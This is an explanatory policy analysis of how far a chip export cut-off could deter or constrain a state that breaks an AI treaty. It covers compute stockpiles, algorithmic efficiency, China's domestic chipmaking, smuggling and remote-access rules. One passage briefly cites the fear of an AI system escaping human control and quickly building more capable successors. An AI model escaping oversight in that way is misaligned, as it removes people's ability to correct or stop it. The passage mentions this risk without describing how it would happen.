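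With 100,000 H100s, a violator could keep up with the leading AI developers for only a year or two, but it could go on building models of the size that led the world in 2025 for as long as its chips lasted. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The violator could match Grok 4's training compute in two months, but a run five times as large would take almost ten months, and one 25 times as large would take four years.

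### Better algorithms

Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, this algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That means efficiency multiplies by about 2.8 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

Even the lowest of these rates would more than make up for broken chips. A violator that kept 85 percent of its chips each year and doubled its efficiency every eight months could do 2.4 times as much useful training per day after one year as at the cut-off, and 5.8 times as much after two. If a level of ability took 10²⁷ FLOP to reach with the methods available at the cut-off, the violator's 100,000 H100s would need 117 days to reach it starting then. Starting a year later, the remaining 85,000 would need about 49 days, and starting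 after two years, the remaining 72,000 would need about 20.

The cost of running finished models has also fallen. For a fixed level of performance, it has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Part of that decline comes from better hardware, which the violator could not buy, but smaller and more efficient models would let it run more copies on the chips it had.

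The violator would have to discover better algorithms itself or learn of them from others. If the coalition's companies published less after the collapse, the violator's progress could slow. It would also have less compute for the experiments that much of this research depends on. Better algorithms would not help it in a race, because the coalition would also use them, on far more chips.

Belfield acknowledged that the case for controlling compute would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose would end with the treaty, so they would not prevent such improvements afterward.

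### A race or a fixed target

Belfield's claim holds when a model's value depends on how it compares with other people's models. This is true for a company that sells access to AI, and largely true for a state that wants to break into computer networks that its rivals defend with their own AI. For both, a stock of chips that does the same work every year loses most of its value within two years, so a cut-off is a heavy penalty.

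The claim fails if the violator only needs AI with a certain level of ability and its existing chips are enough to develop it. A model that could help to design a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if another country had a better model. The same is true of an AI system that escapes human control, which is the outcome Scher and colleagues fear most. They also warn that AI systems able to do AI research might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. If a violator developed such systems on its existing chips, other states might have very little time to respond.

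The fixed target also matters less if the coalition resumes the race with at least ten times the violator's compute, because the coalition will then probably reach the same level first. If the coalition keeps to the pause, the violator can take a year or two and still finish first.

As Scher and colleagues stress, no one knows how much compute a dangerously capable model would require. But supplier states could estimate how much compute a given stock of chips could provide. In one year, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents about 6 × 10²⁸, if they did nothing else. A cut-off could keep a violator from training a model that required many times that much, at least until better algorithms sufficiently reduced the compute needed. If the model required much less, the violator could train it on the chips it already had, so the suppliers would have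 had to act before selling them.

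## How soon a violator could make its own chips

A cut-off leaves a violator with a shrinking stock of chips only if it cannot make new ones. China is the best test case because it is further along in making AI chips than any other likely violator. Its leading AI chip designer, Huawei, is on course to produce about 1.5 million chips in 2026. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and about a third contain foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in.

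### What Huawei produces

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Its median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also faster, so Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's 2026 output would still equal about half of all the computing power China had at the end of 2025. A complete cut-off today would therefore slow the growth of China's computing power but not stop it.

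*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) predicts that the two companies will dominate Chinese AI servers as Nvidia retreats. At its annual conference in September, Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand for its chips, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei also brought forward the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but an earlier launch adds little compute if the factories can make only a few.

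Huawei's current model, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the gap in rated performance to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72, while Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192. Chips far apart in such a system share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published figures showing how much this slows them.

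The best evidence that these chips do useful work comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In December 2026 it announced that its V4.1 Flash model was handling substantial live traffic on Ascend 950 hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged 98,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The system took a median of 277 milliseconds to start answering and then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) adds that DeepSeek used the 950DT, the version with HBM, and that 97.2 percent of the input matched text the system had already processed, so the chips had to process less than 3 percent afresh. Even so, the chips were running a commercial service for real customers rather than a demonstration.

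It demonstrates only inference. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. A violator that can run models on its own chips but not train them would still need imported chips for a forbidden training run.

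Much of the difficulty is in the software that developers use to program the chips. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software mature already and expect DeepSeek to work mainly on Huawei's system by 2028 or even 2027. If they are right, the training problem could disappear well before Huawei's chips catch up.

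### Advanced chips without EUV

Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, prints fine patterns by processing the same layer several times with DUV immersion machines. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's most advanced process and worked out how SMIC had printed its patterns.

To make the transistors' finest lines, the machine probably first prints guide lines 128 nanometres apart. The factory coats both sides of each guide line with a thin film and then removes the guide, which leaves two lines where there was one. Repeating this doubles the number again, and the final lines are 32 nanometres apart.

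The resulting chip packs its transistors about as tightly as one from TSMC's N6 process, which is several generations old. By Epoch AI's figures, the process that TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits twice as many into the same area. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the 5-nanometre class this decade. (These labels are names for generations of chips and no longer measure any particular part.)

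Every extra pass slows production and can introduce a defect or a misalignment. SMIC does not publish its yields, but Epoch AI illustrates how yields fall as chips get larger. Huawei's phone processors are small pieces of silicon, or dies, of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of them worked, then with the same density of defects only 12 percent of 800 square millimetre dies would work. The largest AI processors use dies of about that size.

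Huawei has probably moved to smaller dies for this reason. The older Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. On the same assumption, about 18 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with about 35 percent of the smaller ones.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity conflict. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that sources told the newspaper Nikkei in February that China produced fewer than 20,000 wafers of this class, presumably per month, and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years and possibly another 500,000 by 2030. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative estimate of 45,000 a month for SMIC alone at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. China's second-largest contract chipmaker, Hua Hong, has also reportedly started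 making 7-nanometre chips, but heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

The disagreement matters less for AI chips than it seems to. At a yield of 35 percent, one wafer would provide about 50 working dies of 400 square millimetres, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Even 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 6 million chips a year if SMIC made nothing else. SMIC also has to supply Huawei's phones, but Huawei will produce only 1.5 million AI chips, a quarter of that number. Memory is a more immediate problem for Huawei than wafer capacity.

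### Chinese memory

Two Chinese firms, CXMT and the smaller XMC, have begun to make HBM. Epoch AI estimates that they will supply enough for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. In the forecasts that Epoch AI uses, the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month grows from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

Even so, Huawei could produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The memory shortage should ease by then, with Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM falling from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold. But Nvidia's chips will do much more computing per gigabyte of memory, so Huawei's weaker processors will increasingly hold it back.

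Huawei has found a way to use less HBM. It sells a second version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, with slower memory that is probably similar to phone memory. CXMT already makes that kind in large quantities. The 950PR is suited to the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request, because this stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data movement. It is much less suited to generating the answer.

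### Parts that China bought in time

Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of these chips. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei also obtained processor dies it could not legally buy. In 2024 it bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. When analysts took apart a Huawei 910C chip, they found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms.

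The table shows how much these parts still contribute. The numbers of chips are Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026. The last column converts them to H100 equivalents, at about 0.76 of an H100 for each 910C and 0.5 for each 950 of either version.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
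| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with foreign memory account for more than 40 percent of the computing power, and chips with Chinese HBM for about 14 percent. Extrapolating from Huawei's total output, which nearly doubled in a year, would therefore overestimate what China could do alone. Once the stockpile of foreign memory is gone, Huawei will have only the memory that CXMT and XMC make, plus whatever it can smuggle, for its better chips.

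Huawei's Horinger data centre, one of the largest sites running Chinese-designed chips, probably also relies heavily on Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory, because nearly all its chips appear to be Ascend 910Cs. In their November 2026 comparison, Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and estimated that four buildings, three of which were running, could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. From Huawei's sales at the time, they inferred that the site held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 percent interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world (3 to 12 percent across the interval). They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

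Chipmaking machines are harder to count as a stockpile, because a factory uses them as soon as they arrive. China may have bought some of its 90 DUV immersion machines from ASML in 2024 as a precaution against tighter controls and others for ordinary expansion, but it is impossible to tell which from the sales figures. Either way, the machines keep making chips after a ban on new machines. Chips from SMIC count as domestic in most statistics even though SMIC prints them with Dutch equipment.

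### Chinese chipmaking machines

Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, began making Chinese DUV immersion machines in 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's output at 130. If Aishengna keeps to its plan, it will have made about 25 machines by the end of 2027, far fewer than China bought from ASML in 2024 alone.

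How well the Chinese machines work is also uncertain. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna has delivered its first five, which chip factories must now test. The programme aims to make 28-nanometre chips, several generations behind those SMIC makes with ASML's machines. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that mass production depends on how fast, accurately and reliably a machine works over thousands of wafers. Still, even mediocre machines would be valuable to China after a cut-off that ended ASML's servicing.

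China is further along in making other chipmaking equipment. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in machines for etching and for depositing thin films. KLA is easy to outsell in these machines, though, because it mainly makes inspection equipment.

China's EUV machine exists only as a prototype. *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a Reuters investigation by Potkin, reports that a team including former ASML engineers completed it in Shenzhen in early 2025. As of that December, when Reuters reported on it, the machine generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The team took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, and has struggled to replace optics made by the German firm Zeiss. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider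 2030 more realistic.

Even if a prototype machine produced a working chip, volume production would still be a long way off. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips from its machines appeared in 2019. China should need less time, because it knows that the method works and has ASML's machines to copy. But experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that it can develop a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export restrictions are pointless. The latest prototype is a light source from the start-up Langdao Silex, which claims that 90 percent of the light source's components are Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years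 from mass production and names its power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

Huawei is also trying to do without EUV by stacking layers of processor circuits. It hopes that in 2031 two layers of 5-nanometre-class circuits will match the density of one 1.4-nanometre layer. Huawei is applying the method to phone chips first and does not plan to use it in an Ascend AI chip until 2030. Large AI dies are much harder to stack because both layers have to work, and a larger die is more likely to have a defect. On Epoch AI's assumption about defects, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would.

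China can still import many of the machines that this stacking requires. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, got 27 percent of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Some Chinese buyers may be preparing for a ban, but Huawei's plans would also explain the purchases.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics of export controls argue that they have pushed China to replace foreign technology sooner than it otherwise would have. Supporters reply that the controls have prevented it from doing so. Huawei's history offers evidence for both views. Ahmad and Wagner recount that Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until American controls ended the relationship in late 2020. Without them, Huawei might well have kept buying from TSMC. Instead it worked with SMIC, and about three years later, in late 2023, it introduced a phone processor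 made in China that was a generation behind the one TSMC had been making for it.

DeepSeek's work on Huawei's Ascend chips also supports the critics. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, so it has been writing software that makes Huawei's chips easier to use. Epoch AI describes how this process could reinforce itself. Controls push more work onto Ascend chips, developers find problems with them, and Huawei fixes the problems, which attracts more work. Without controls, Chinese developers would do less work on Ascend chips, because they prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

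The supporters can cite three people close to the Chinese effort, who told Reuters that the controls had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that controls restrict the improvements Huawei most needs and make it unlikely to catch up. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which put Nvidia's 2026 output at only about 25 times Huawei's. CFR's claim is closer to the truth if only Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM are counted, since Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times as large as that.

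Part of the dispute comes from treating all controls alike. A ban on AI chips gives Chinese firms a reason to buy from Huawei, while a ban on HBM and chipmaking machines limits how much Huawei can make for them. Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet demand, so more demand does little to raise its output in the short term. The supporters are therefore probably right about how many chips China can make over the next few years. The critics have a better case on software, which needs no imported machines, and perhaps on the 2030s, when today's investment in equipment may produce results.

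Nobody can observe how hard China would have tried without controls. Its EUV project dates from about 2019, a year after Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines, which fits the critics' account. But one of Reuters' sources said the aim was to remove the United States from China's supply chains altogether, and China might have pursued that aim without controls, only more slowly.

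Selling chips might not slow it down either. CFR calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those sales might take customers from Huawei, but they would also give Chinese developers a large stock of chips they could keep using after a cut-off.

### Preparing while the treaty lasts

An AI treaty backed by the threat of a chip cut-off would create the same incentive to prepare. Every party would know from the first day that it could lose its suppliers if it cheated or if others accused it of cheating. Its companies might still prefer imported chips, but its government would have a reason to pay for domestic factories as insurance. Building them would be legal unless the treaty restricted it, and other parties would find it hard to tell whether a government feared a false accusation or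 planned to cheat.

Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei give a rough idea of how much difference a few years could make. The table below counts only chips with Chinese HBM. It compares Huawei's output with 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. The 2030 figure comes from a scenario that is optimistic for China, in which its memory makers expand their HBM capacity 18-fold in four years.

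| Year | Huawei's annual output in H100-equivalents | Time to make the equivalent of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.12 million | 10 months |
| 2028 | About 1 million | 5 weeks |
| 2030 (optimistic) | 12 to 18 million | 2 to 3 days |

If China broke a treaty in 2026 and was cut off, it could still build one such cluster a year from Chinese HBM, plus whatever it could do with the 950PR. By 2030 it might build more than a hundred. The penalty would then no longer prevent China from training a model of that size, even if it had no imported chips left. These forecasts probably depend on China continuing to import machines and spare parts, so a cut-off that included equipment and servicing would reduce the later figures, especially if the supplier states imposed it before the factories were complete.

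The penalty would last longer against a violator that has to keep up with its rivals. Nvidia is expanding too, and in 2028 Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even on the optimistic estimate, Huawei's 2030 output would be 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

Those comparisons assume that Nvidia keeps expanding. If a treaty stopped its parties from training larger models, American companies would have less reason to buy millions of new chips each year. China's chip production might not slow as much, because its government would be building factories as insurance as well as for profit. The gap could then close faster under the treaty than it has so far.

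Few countries other than China could prepare for a cut-off by building their own chip industry. China has had thousands of engineers working on chips and chipmaking machines, large state subsidies and a huge domestic market, and it still depends on foreign equipment. A smaller state would do better to stockpile finished chips, which takes months instead of decades. For most parties, the penalty would therefore weaken only as fast as their stockpiles grew.

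How fast the penalty weakens for China depends mainly on how much HBM its own factories can make. Supplier states would judge the threat's remaining strength better by tracking how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM than by following Huawei's launch dates or pictures of an EUV prototype.

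## How much gets through a cut-off

Estimates of how fast a violator would fall behind assume that it gets no foreign chips after the cut-off. The American export controls on China since October 2022 are the closest test of that assumption, and a great deal has got through them. By ChinaTalk's count, foreign AI chips provide about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies. The companies bought a few of these chips before the controls began and got the rest afterwards by smuggling them in, renting them abroad or buying them with the US government's permission.

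| Source of China's compute | Median estimate in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

### Rules that kept changing

The October 2022 controls restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower links. Tighter limits in October 2023 covered both of these chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power.

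Meanwhile the controls spread to other goods and countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces export controls. In December 2024 its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted more chipmaking equipment and expanded the foreign direct product rule. A month later its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set limits for most of the world. Close allies could buy freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could buy nothing. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), each remaining country could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the framework, and nobody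 enforced it.

Policy on sales to China then reversed. The ban on the H20 lasted from April to July 2025, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. In November 2026 the bureau tightened the controls again, this time on compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

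Chinese developers have never faced a complete cut-off, because in every year since 2022 they could legally buy some useful chips, rent better ones abroad, or both.

### Smuggling

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Its estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Part of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers who stated their stock listed an average of about 1,200 processors if they sold whole servers and about 400 if they sold separate cards. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, although the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

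Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. It estimated the total using two methods. Both repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain quantity, and the spread of the results gave the range.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling at the point where chips leave lawful trade. It listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Its median estimate was 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

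Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, all of it in April and May 2025, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion arrived. In the other case, Bloomberg journalists found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

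The correction for undetected smuggling matters even more than these two cases. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of all the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It based the one-quarter figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

The other estimate starts from the Chinese black market. It multiplies the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sold that year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who didn't use a dealer. The median is 700,000 chips, and the range is 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two medians are close, but that is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both estimates depend on press reports and probably count some of the same chips.

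Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port. But with a gap this large in trade with Malaysia alone, the total is unlikely to be much below Epoch AI's lower limit of 290,000.

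Smuggling also grew quickly, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Much of the increase came from better chips, since the number of chips rose only from 169,000 to 280,000. Tighter controls also contributed. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips during the three months when the H20 was banned.

The United States has responded mainly by prosecuting smugglers and requiring licences for exports to the countries they use. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence*, published by Lawfare (2025), describes this enforcement as slow and reactive, and the bureau responsible as short of staff and money. In the Supermicro case, the indictment came long after the bureau first held shipments to the front company. Investigators can reconstruct such a scheme afterwards, but by then the chips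 are in China, where selling them is legal.

Licence requirements tend to move smuggling elsewhere. The United States extended its controls to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly to prevent diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in May 2025 that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later, the United States listed five more countries with a high risk of diversion, including Brazil.

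A government could afford to buy chips on the black market. Dealers charge up to about twice the manufacturer's price, so 100,000 H100s that normally sell for $25,000 each might cost a violator $5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. Assembling that many in one place would be harder, because many dealers sell a few hundred at a time and large orders attract attention. One broker's $120 million order triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Nvidia also would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it is uncertain how well other engineers could repair one.

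### Compute rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that was barred from importing H100 chips could lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia. American controls covered the export of chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

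Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk reached its median estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents by adding up known and suspected clusters and allowing for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is over a site in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, through the American cloud company Oracle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower limit of 670,000 and an upper limit of about 9 million. These are limits on how much of the 16 million H100-equivalents owned by the main American cloud companies could serve Chinese customers, excluding the share rented by American AI labs. The upper limit is high because the cloud companies disclose so little, and it is not evidence that China rents close to 9 million.

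ChinaTalk doubts that this compute is useful for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would matter little to a run entirely inside one foreign data centre. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, seems to have been training this way, since people familiar with the company expect the new restrictions to delay a model it is still training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, ten months after the House of Representatives voted to control such remote access. It regulates the chips in the data centre, not the computing time.

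Under the new rule, anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a data centre must get a licence if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 has almost 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

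The test is harder to evade than a count at one site. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule adds together the compute of data centres that are linked to work as one. The rule also applies to data centres that take on Chinese customers after receiving their chips, and to American chips built into foreign-made servers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

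Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. These must be monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

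Compute for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, is exempt from the data centre test. ByteDance could therefore keep renting compute for TikTok's recommendations. But the same chips can train a language model, so somebody has to check what the customer is running. The rule also allows exceptions, because the bureau will consider licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default.

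The threshold would be too high for a treaty. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s could reach their draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. A developer could also try to rent just under the threshold from each of several unconnected providers. It could not easily train one model across them, but it could run copies of a finished model at each.

Providers must also know who their customers are. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed's chips were supposed to belong to a Singaporean cloud company, but officials suspect it of selling remote access to Chinese firms. At another site in Johor, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology firm Alibaba, according to the New York Times.

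Early signs suggest that the rule is having an effect. By late November, data centres in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7 percent since the end of October. Other market changes could also have lowered the price.

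### Sales that Washington allowed

Legal sales are the easiest leak to measure, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought A800s and H800s equivalent to about 155,000 H100s in the year before the United States banned them. It estimates that H20s added the equivalent of another 224,000, and a similar AMD chip about 22,000. In total, China bought the equivalent of roughly 400,000 H100s under the controls, on top of some 63,000 from before the controls.

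The H800 could be sold because the export limit was badly chosen. It restricted the speed of links between chips, but slower links make training less convenient without doing much to prevent it. The H20 was a better compromise if Washington's aim was to hinder training, but its fast memory made it very good at running finished models. Limits designed for one of these uses can have almost no effect on the other.

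The decision to allow H200 sales to China could have outweighed all of these, even though it caps them at half of American sales and the US government wants 25 percent of the revenue. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that up to one million chips could qualify. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a similar CNAS estimate of about 900,000. A million H200s would provide one million H100-equivalents, about one and a half times what smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Most of these sales did not happen, but only because Beijing held them back.

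The supplier's own government allowed this leak for commercial and diplomatic reasons, while the concerns that led to the controls remained. Customs officers and investigators could not have prevented a leak of this kind.

### Effects on Chinese developers

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A chief executive might say this to win sympathy or excuse a weak product, but the companies' behaviour is more convincing evidence of a shortage. They pay up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips and rent compute thousands of kilometres away. The largest, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to *Why China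 isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman).

The chip shortage has been much less visible in Chinese models. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, a model of about the same ability. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might soon lag by up to nine months. These figures do not establish a trend, since the first compares only two models and the second is a forecast.

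Lags of four to nine months are surprisingly short for a country with about a tenth of the rest of the world's compute. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If ability depended only on the size of the largest run, a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute would be about 17 months behind. Chinese developers have stayed closer than that partly because it takes less compute to follow than to lead. They already know which methods work, and the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

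A state that broke a pause might not have this help. If every party had stopped at the same level, a violator trying to go further would have no better model to copy. A shortage of chips could therefore hold it back more than the Chinese record suggests. But if the other states resumed the race and overtook it, the violator could try to distil their models, unless they also denied it access.

The best evidence of what a sudden loss of compute would do comes from late November 2026. Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, usually has a major release every six months, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That would be a large effect, given that Moonshot would keep its chips in China and could go on using Chinese-made ones.

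The expectation is plausible but probably not typical. Rented compute is about 36 percent of ChinaTalk's total for China. If a developer's progress were proportional to its compute, losing that share would lengthen a six-month interval to a little over nine months. Moonshot would have to get about half of its compute from foreign data centres for the interval to double. Some developers may well rely on them that much, because the chips abroad are newer. Moonshot also has a reason to make the restrictions sound harmful, since the bureau is still taking comments on the rule.

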